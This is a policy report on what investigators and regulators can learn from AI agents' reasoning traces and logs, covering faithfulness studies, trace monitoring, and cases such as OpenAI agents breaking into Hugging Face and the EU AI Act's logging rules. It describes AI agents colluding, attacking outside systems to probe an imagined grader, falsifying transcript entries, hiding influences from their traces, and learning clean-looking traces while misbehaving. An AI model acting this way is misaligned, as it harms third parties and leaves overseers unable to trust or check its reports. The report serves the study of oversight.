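An agent at work rarely gets a hint in the question, but it may find one in the emails, web pages and files it reads. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 downloadable models for their views on matters such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and supplied evidence of what the user would like to hear. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The text either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it, for example from a chain of emails.

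Gema and colleagues counted a trace as open only if it recorded the decision to tailor the answer; mentioning the evidence was not enough. Among answers that followed the preference, all 15 models recorded this decision less often when the evidence came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference.

Instructions did not reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every piece of information to its source, the gap in silent tailoring between the two routes narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On some of the seven, it narrowed only because the models became less open about evidence in the user's message. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not close the gap either.

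They then gave the transcripts to another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and asked it to detect the tailoring. They measured its success as the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen tailored answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen untailored one, so guessing would score 50%. It scored between 71% and 73% with the trace and almost as well without it. The trace added one or two points when the evidence was in the user's message and no detectable amount when the evidence came through a tool. A weaker monitor gained two to three points from the trace in every condition.

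The café's fake invoice also reached the agent through a tool, so the agent's trace may be least informative about what the investigator wants to know. The comparison is not exact, because these models were giving opinions rather than making payments, and the researchers had written the tool call for them. A preference in an old email is also a much weaker influence than an instruction to pay.

### Why traces are still worth reading

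Traces have revealed intentions that would have been hard to see from actions alone. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent wrote in its trace that it planned to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. Someone who saw only the finished code might have taken this for a mistake. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) report that OpenAI thinks its trace monitoring would probably have caught its agents' intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face's systems if the monitoring had been running.

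The planted hints may also be an unfairly hard test, because a model can follow a hint without reasoning about it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to do the task, as it might when planning a long sequence of transfers. It also cites evidence that models can keep writing out their reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. The investigator can't easily tell from the text whether the model needed the reasoning or had already settled on its answer.

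Training can make traces less informative. Researchers at OpenAI found that when they penalised a model for bad intentions in its trace, it learned to write harmless-looking traces and continued the bad behaviour. If regulators fine firms for what agents write in their traces, developers have a reason to train for clean traces, and regulators lose evidence they rely on. A regulator that uses traces should at least ask the developer whether it rewarded or penalised the model for their content during training.

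The newest models are already harder to monitor in this way. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are substantially less useful for monitoring. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, which weakens the argument that models have to reveal their plans because they need to write out their reasoning to complete tasks. However, OpenAI based its warning largely on tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and it found Astra less likely overall than an earlier model to break security and safety restrictions.

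Traces can also become hard to read. In a report on agents that had misbehaved, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations next to the original traces. A regulator reading such traces would rely on the developer's interpretations as well as its records. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give governments and other qualified outsiders access to the raw traces, and regularly publish measurements of how readable, faithful and useful for monitoring the traces are. Each measurement they propose has been published by at least one of the three leading developers, but none of the three has published the full set.

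### What interpretability tools can add

Interpretability tools examine the calculations inside a model instead of the text it writes, and they can show that a trace is wrong. When researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, they found that it combined a rough estimate of the sum with other calculations. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the digits and carried the one, the method taught in school. In another case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The trace looked like a derivation, but the tools showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint.

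Such findings take a lot of computing power and expert time. They also require access to the model's internals, which a deployer's logs do not provide. Barez and colleagues say that current tools often do not scale to the largest models.

Even with that access, the tools may not identify the cause. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled concepts. They gave an AI investigator a transcript of some odd behaviour and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. The investigator did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that did alter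 the behaviour.

The researchers found the cause by changing the prompt and running the model again, as in a replay. Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. After the researchers renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it misread the code in only 1 of 30, which showed that the names had caused the misreadings. A complete investigation of this kind cost about $1 to $2, though it did not require reconstructing an inbox or simulating a bank.

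Karvonen and colleagues do not conclude that the tools are useless, and the same kinds of tools have helped uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The tools matter most when editing the input cannot settle a question, such as whether an agent behaved well only because it suspected a test, but in those cases there is usually nothing to check the tools' findings against. For now, an interpretability finding can give an investigator something to test or a reason to doubt a trace, but by itself it is weak proof of a cause.

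### What a regulator may infer from a trace

A trace is more informative when it mentions something than when it doesn't. If the café agent's trace quotes a hidden line from the email, the investigator knows that the line reached the model. The investigator still doesn't know whether the line caused the payment, since the agent may have noticed it and paid for another reason.

How much silence means depends on how often the model discloses what influences it. Suppose the investigator thinks it equally likely that a hidden line caused the payment and that it had no effect, and assumes that the trace would mention the line only if it had an effect. With a model that discloses such influences 25% of the time, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the 2025 experiment, silence lowers the probability that the line was the cause from 50% to 43%:

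0.75 / (0.75 + 1) ≈ 0.43

With a model that discloses them 90% of the time, like the best one in Young's experiment, the probability falls to 9%. Both rates come from quiz questions, and the rate for an agent that pays invoices could be quite different. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat an innocent-looking trace as grounds for clearing an agent or the firm behind it.

Nor should it treat an incriminating trace as a confession. Barez and colleagues point out that people also give false reasons for what they do, but that in critical matters others can check their account against documents. They want the same for traces. Many statements in a trace can be checked:

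| Statement in the café agent's trace | What could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|
| "The invoice matches an order." | The reply from the accounting system in the agent's log, and the accounting system's own records |
| "I have confirmed the new account with the supplier." | A logged message to the supplier, and the supplier's copy of it |
| "The manager will check the details." | The chain's approval rules, and a record of what the approval screen showed |
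| "Paying on time matters more than another check." | Repeated replays with the due date removed or the instructions changed |

Suppose an agent records in its trace that it checked an invoice with the supplier and paid it because of the due date. If the supplier never received a message, the agent reported a check it did not make. The stated reason for paying is the hardest part to verify because no outside record of it exists. But if the agent pays just as often when invoices have no due date, the due date probably wasn't the reason.

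## What have investigators learned from the records of autonomous systems?

Four cases show that how much investigators can learn from an autonomous system's records depends heavily on who gives them access and on what terms. Two cases concern self-driving cars, and two concern AI agents. Self-driving cars are not AI agents in the sense used here, but the companies behind them hold the logs in much the same way. Only one of the systems, Cruise's driverless taxi, was fully in public use.

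| Case | Status of the system | Who investigated | What they could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Test car on a public road, with a human operator | A federal accident investigator | Uber's data for the whole trip, plus separate data from the car's maker |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Driverless taxi in public use | Federal and state regulators | At first, whatever Cruise showed or sent them |
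| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents under test | Three outside researchers | About 1,300 transcripts, but not the main model |
| Anthropic, July to October 2026 | Models in tests and internal use | Anthropic itself | Its own stored transcripts and its own models |

### Uber in Tempe: why the car did not brake

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend changes but not order them, investigated the crash.

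Uber gave the investigators a comprehensive dataset for the 39 minutes the car had spent on public roads. When they asked, it also supplied a playback of what the sensors had registered. From this the investigators built a timeline of how the software had interpreted Herzberg, condensed here:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
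| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still at first, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still at first, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around it |
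| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software recognised an emergency but held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

The software tracked Herzberg from the first detection until the crash, but each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, several of them standing still. It never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber's design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

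The failure to brake had a different cause. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited one second after detecting an emergency. During that second it checked the hazard, and the operator could take over. Uber had designed the software to brake hard after the delay only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the impact. By then, braking could no longer prevent the collision. Uber's setup also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the experimental software was driving.

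The investigators could see the classification changing in the recorded data, but they needed to know how Uber had designed the software before they could tell that each change discarded the tracking history.

The NTSB depended on Uber for much of this evidence. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the group that examined the software included the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and an adviser from Volvo. Volvo's standard control modules also recorded the seconds around the impact, and their data on the car's movements agreed with Uber's. But the modules did not record how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so the most important column of the timeline comes from Uber's data alone.

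The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The dashboard video misleadingly suggests that such an operator would have had little chance, because Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the collision. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see considerably more than the video showed. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone, and a camera inside the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

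Volvo and Uber ran the tests of what might have prevented the crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. These results are plausible, but each company had a reason to want its own product to do well.

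Uber also failed to supervise its operators properly. The NTSB found that it rarely reviewed camera footage from earlier trips, which could have shown whether operators were watching the road. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

### Cruise in San Francisco: a report without the dragging

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then pulled over instead of remaining stopped, dragging her about 20 feet.

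More than 100 Cruise employees knew that one of the company's robotaxis had dragged a pedestrian before Cruise briefed officials the next day, according to a law firm's investigation that Cruise commissioned and published. The employees who gave the briefings planned to play a 45-second video and let the "video speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed.

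Different regulators then learned the facts at different times:

- **3 October:** Cruise gave the full video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator. It then filed a written report that left out the dragging, as NHTSA's *Consent Order* recounts.
- **5 October:** An analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises passenger services that use self-driving cars, sent Cruise a request for data, according to the *Declaration of Bezawit Dilgassa*.
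- **11 October:** Cruise filed its second federal report, again without the dragging.
- **19 October:** The California commission received the full video, according to JNY Law's *What to Know*, a law firm's account of the case.
- **24 October:** California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It had learned of the dragging from the federal regulator.
- **3 November:** Cruise described the dragging in a written federal report for the first time.

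The federal regulator had the video from the first day, so the misleading report did less damage than it could have. The California commission had to wait two weeks for the same video. In this case, a single unedited record was more useful to a regulator than two formal reports. Someone at the regulator still had to watch the video to the end, because neither the briefing nor the report indicated what to look for.

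Cruise's penalties came to about $2.1 million, including a $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA. A criminal case added a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement under which prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks its promises, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise had offered the CPUC $75,000, and the commission ordered it to explain why it should not pay more. Cruise then paid the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld information (Carrier Management, 2024). Losing its permits probably hurt Cruise more than the fines. It paused its driving operations nationwide, and its chief executive and several other senior staff left.

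Investigators reached different conclusions about intent. The law firm interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead regulators in the briefings. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. In the criminal case, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for filing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. Both findings can be true because the first concerns the briefings and the second concerns the written report.

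As part of the settlement, Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without serious injuries. It also agreed to report regularly on its operations, software updates and known traffic violations. The settlement thus addressed an incomplete report largely by requiring more reporting from Cruise, and it did not give the regulator a way to search the cars' data itself.

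### OpenAI and Hugging Face: six days with the transcripts

The largest published investigation of AI agents' records so far concerns agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026. OpenAI had tens of thousands of them working on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

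OpenAI invited two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, on matters such as the agents' instructions, reasoning, collaboration and attempts at concealment. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment but used about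 $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI.

The first visit was meant to be the only one. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample probably contains more evidence about the break-in than about the planning that preceded it. After the investigators noted such limitations in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. Together the two sets came to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files that the agents had split up to share.

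To estimate how much was missing from their collection of transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. The result suggested that the agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A regulator could check an agent's log in the same way, by drawing random transactions from bank statements and looking for each one in the log.

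#### What the agents were trying to do

The transcripts point to a stranger explanation for the attack than the simple motive given in early accounts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that the agents had wanted to steal the solutions to their exercises.

Many of the agents had exercises they could not solve in the permitted way, a flaw that affects an estimated 30% to 40% of the ExploitGym targets. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the exercises. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated grader would examine their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. As the researchers understood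 it, OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment and unethical. They joined anyway because they expected the shared research to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. When they wrote about hiding what they had done, they usually had the imagined grader in mind, not the people at OpenAI.

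The investigators learned from the reasoning traces that the agents were acting on a false belief about the grader, which a list of their actions could not have revealed. Reasoning traces are often incomplete guides to what influences a model, but the message board provides some support in this case, because the agents also discussed the grader with each other and divided up the work of deceiving it. The investigation still lacks a replay in which the agents know that nobody will read their transcripts. If they no longer attacked Hugging Face under that condition, the explanation would be much stronger.

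#### What the investigators could not establish

The investigators could not run that test because they had no access to the main model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use it either. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The order of events matters a great deal when hundreds of agents are copying one another's discoveries. Uber's data placed the operator's hand on the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, but OpenAI's transcripts recorded only roughly when each agent started and finished. OpenAI said it did not have time to reconstruct the rest, so the investigators worked out approximate times themselves.

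Most of the transcripts were missing some activity, and some broke off early. Agents had also exchanged information in places the main board did not cover. They had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only in small and obvious tests, though the investigators could not rule out subtler cases.

Some evidence had disappeared before the investigation began. In late June, agents had been leaving one another messages on an OpenAI server. When their activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI opened a security investigation and replaced the server with a fresh copy. This was a sensible way to remove an intruder, but it erased the messages. OpenAI restarted the experiments on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again.

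The greatest difficulty was the volume of material. A single transcript could run to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, so three people could read only a small part of the material. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues found these AI analysts unreliable. The analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which may have made deceptive behaviour sound more innocent than it was. They also ran on one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators did not catch an analyst lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

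Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand, but some mistakes survived for a long time. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of a project, when it was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated much of the others' work. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the report might have misdescribed how the whole group was organised.

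#### Was this good access?

The investigators thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had brought in outsiders while its own inquiry was under way, and had supplied unredacted transcripts and more data when they asked for it. The investigators spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. Their published report states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

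Critics thought the terms were far too restrictive. flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role*, a post on a security blog, objects that OpenAI chose the period, assembled the data, paid for the computing and held the right to redact. It adds that policymakers received "a claim and no artifact to replay". The period also left out important events. OpenAI has said agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, and kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

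The investigators' own account supports part of this criticism. They wrote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators with a legal right to the records would have had less reason to worry about future invitations.

METR had set out what it thought such inquiries need shortly before the investigation. Its list, as The Decoder reported it, is a useful measure of the access that followed:

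| Access METR called for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Most of the relevant transcripts, with gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None; training was outside the scope |
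| For deeper inquiries, retraining with parts of the data removed | None |

METR also expected that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The six days were enough to establish much of what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but not to explain why training had produced agents that would behave this way, which OpenAI would need to know to prevent a repetition.

### Anthropic: incidents waiting in the archive

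OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet and found three incidents in which Claude models had crossed the boundary of a test. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

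Anthropic then ran a much larger search. By September it had scanned 481 million transcripts and the number of incidents stood at four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four occurred in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, whose instructions described a simulation without internet access. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

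Anthropic had recorded these runs and could have found the incidents earlier, but it searched for them only after another company's agents had caused a scandal. OpenAI was also slow, taking at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had detected the attack from its own records and contacted the FBI. It counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

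An automated monitor that wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless transcripts would still produce about 4,800 false alarms in this archive of 481 million, and investigators would have to find a handful of real incidents among them. A regulator with direct access to a large developer's logs would have the same problem, and would know less than the developer about what normal activity looks like.

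Because Anthropic owned the models, it could run a test that the investigators at OpenAI could not. It edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then let the model continue. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. This counts against the explanation that the model attacked only because it believed nothing was real. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned but narrow, and found no attempt to conceal evidence. This is a company's assessment of its own product, but Anthropic published the transcript for others to examine, so outsiders have some evidence to check it against.

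A search also finds only the kind of incident it was designed to find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a further automated search of recent tests of unreleased models. The search looked for models breaking out of their test environments and for mistakes in how those environments were set up. It found several setup mistakes that models had used, but none that had led to a break-in elsewhere.

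In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police had treated the tip as spam, and they called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

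The August search could easily have missed this tip. Anthropic was searching tests of unreleased models, and Haiku 4.5 was already on the market. A model also does not have to break into anything to fill in a public web form. Finding the tip would have required a search for messages that models had sent to outside organisations without authorisation. The police could not have run that search, because their only record was a tip that looked like spam.

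## What can regulators demand from companies that run AI agents today?

The outside investigators at OpenAI had no legal right to the transcripts they read. A public authority has such a right only if the law lets it demand records. The EU has detailed rules on AI logs, but they cover few agents, and the main rules do not apply until December 2027. American authorities can compel many more companies to hand over records, but no general US law requires companies to log what their agents do.

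### The AI Act's rules on logs

The AI Act treats AI much as older EU laws treat lifts and toys. Companies must meet certain requirements before they sell a product, and national market surveillance authorities check the products on sale. The Act's logging rules cover only systems that it classifies as high-risk. Four provisions matter most:

1. **Article 12** requires the provider to build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use.
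2. **Article 19** requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
3. **Article 26(6)** places the same duty on deployers for the logs under their control.
4. **Article 21(2)** requires the provider to give an authority access to the logs if the authority makes a reasoned request.

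Article 12 specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant.

Article 21(2) is the closest the Act comes to giving regulators direct access to logs, but it has two important limits. The authority has to explain why it wants a particular system's logs, so it cannot search many companies' logs for a suspicious account number. The duty also binds only providers, and only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 21*). The Article leaves unclear whether "access" could include a login to the provider's system as well as a copy of the logs.

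### When the rules start to apply

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

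Even then, older systems are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. A provider that puts a hiring agent on the market in November 2027 would have this exemption, and could keep selling further copies of the same type and model under it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

How long agents stay exempt will therefore depend on what counts as a significant change. Developers often replace the model under an agent without changing the product's name or interface. If regulators treat a new model as a significant change, most agents will lose the exemption quickly. Otherwise, some could stay outside the logging rules for years while their behaviour changes a great deal.

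### Is an ordinary office agent high-risk?

The café chain's purchasing agent is almost certainly not high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its substantive duties apply only to high-risk ones. An agent is high-risk only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight areas, which include education, employment and access to essential services. Buying oat milk falls within none of these areas, and the €1,900 loss is irrelevant because the classification depends on a system's intended use.

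The answer changes if the chain gives the same agent a different job. Suppose a manager tells it to sort through 300 applications for barista jobs and pick ten people to interview. Filtering job applications is a listed high-risk use. Under Article 25, a company that changes a general system's purpose to a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties. Just by typing a new instruction, the café chain could become responsible for logging, documentation and answering requests under Article 21, probably without knowing it.

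The chain would need help from the company that made the agent. The 2026 amendments require the original provider to supply documentation, information about known failures and targeted technical access. But this duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Makers of general office agents have an obvious reason to include this prohibition in their terms. The company legally responsible for the logs might then be the one least able to produce them.

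### Who has the logs, and who may ask for them?

Suppose the chain's agent is high-risk, and the chain runs the scaffolding on its own computers. The provider can truthfully answer an Article 21 request for logs by saying it has none. The authority then has to ask the chain, which as a deployer must keep its own logs and cooperate with the authorities. If the chain instead rented the agent as an online service, a request to the provider would yield more.

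Which authority can make these demands depends on who developed the model. Since the 2026 amendments, the European Commission's AI Office has had sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider, or another company in the provider's group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. It supervises deployers of these systems only if they belong to the same group.

| How the café chain gets its agent | Who supervises the agent's provider | Who supervises the chain |
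|---|---|---|
| It rents a finished agent from the model's developer | AI Office | National authority |
| It rents an agent from a software firm that uses another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| It builds an agent on another company's model | National authority, since the chain is the provider | National authority |

In the first arrangement, the records of one payment fall under two authorities. The AI Office can question the developer, and the national authority can question the chain. The two must cooperate, but neither alone can demand the whole record from both companies. Among the exceptions, national authorities remain responsible for agents that manage critical infrastructure, and financial supervisors remain responsible for many of the agents that banks provide.

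A national authority that suspects a provider supervised by the AI Office of an infringement can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. It can order companies to keep any data it needs to assess compliance, but unless it did so quickly, a developer that stores records for only 30 days would have deleted its copy before the four months were up.

### Inspections, data and source code

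A separate law, Regulation 2019/1020 on market surveillance, gives national authorities broader powers. They can demand documents and data relevant to a product's compliance, make unannounced inspections, enter business premises and start investigations on their own initiative. The AI Act extends these powers to all the AI systems it covers, including those that are not high-risk, and lets authorities carry out some inspections remotely.

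For high-risk systems, Article 74 also gives the authority full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, where the authority needs them for its task. The authority can get the source code too, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other checks or found them insufficient. These powers are more useful for learning how a provider built an agent than for finding out what one customer's agent did at a particular time.

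The AI Office's new powers over AI systems cover records more explicitly. The European Union's amending regulation lets the Office's inspectors examine and copy data on any medium, question staff and seal records during an inspection. They can enter premises only in the EU, so they could not visit a company's engineers and servers in California, but they can also inspect remotely. If national law requires a judge's permission to enter, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not decide whether the investigation is necessary.

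The AI Office can request information from a company or issue a decision ordering the company to provide it. The company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. If it defies a decision, it risks a fine and daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The AI Office can also order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. This comes closer to direct access than Article 21 does, because inspectors can find the relevant entries themselves.

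These powers all exist to check compliance with the AI Act, which limits their use against an ordinary agent. An authority could ask the café chain for records to check whether its agent is really high-risk or does something the Act prohibits. It would have a weak case for reading the chain's logs just to find out who sent a fake invoice, which is a job for the police under ordinary criminal law. The AI Office, too, may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act.

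Data protection authorities may be able to get the chain's logs more easily. The General Data Protection Regulation lets them obtain all the personal data and other information they need for their work, and enter premises where companies process such data. The chain's logs contain the manager's name and the suppliers' emails, so these powers could apply to the logs whether or not the agent is high-risk. But the authority would have to be investigating how the chain handled personal data, not whether its agent paid the wrong account.

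### Incident reports

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably played a part. It normally has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete.

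Article 73 also protects evidence. A provider must inform the authorities before it investigates an incident in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If a developer patched an agent after an incident, investigators could no longer test the version that failed. The rule allows the patch, but it gives the authorities a chance to ask for a copy of that version first.

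The duty has little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply. Even then, it would not cover the café chain's fraud, because the chain's agent is not high-risk and €1,900 is unlikely to count as serious harm to property.

### What the Commission can demand from model developers

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, which most agents run on. These rules are already in force, and the Commission can enforce them through the AI Office. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can fine developers for false, incomplete or misleading answers.

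If this information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. In either case, it can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. With this access, investigators could rerun an incident on the model that caused it, which the outside investigators at OpenAI could not do.

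Articles 91 and 92 do not mention the logs of customers' agents. The Commission could argue that it needs some of these logs to check whether a developer tracks and reports serious incidents, as Article 55 requires for models with systemic risk. Even then, it would get only what the developer had stored. The rules for models also include no power to enter premises, though the AI Office has that power for AI systems.

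### The first requests for information

The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins before its new powers began, according to Foo's 31 July report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 24 August, three weeks after it gained those powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

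In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) gives a detailed account. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said its requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

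On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission had asked for more detail on the breaches and asked whether they affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

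Four months after its powers began, the AI Office was still working from the companies' written answers. This is a normal way to start an inquiry, and the office is small, with 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But the companies decided which transcripts to draw on for their answers, unless the AI Office had asked for particular ones.

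### Does the Act cover an agent that escapes from a test?

The Commission first has to show that the Act applies. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act's drafters had not foreseen agents escaping during tests. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service.

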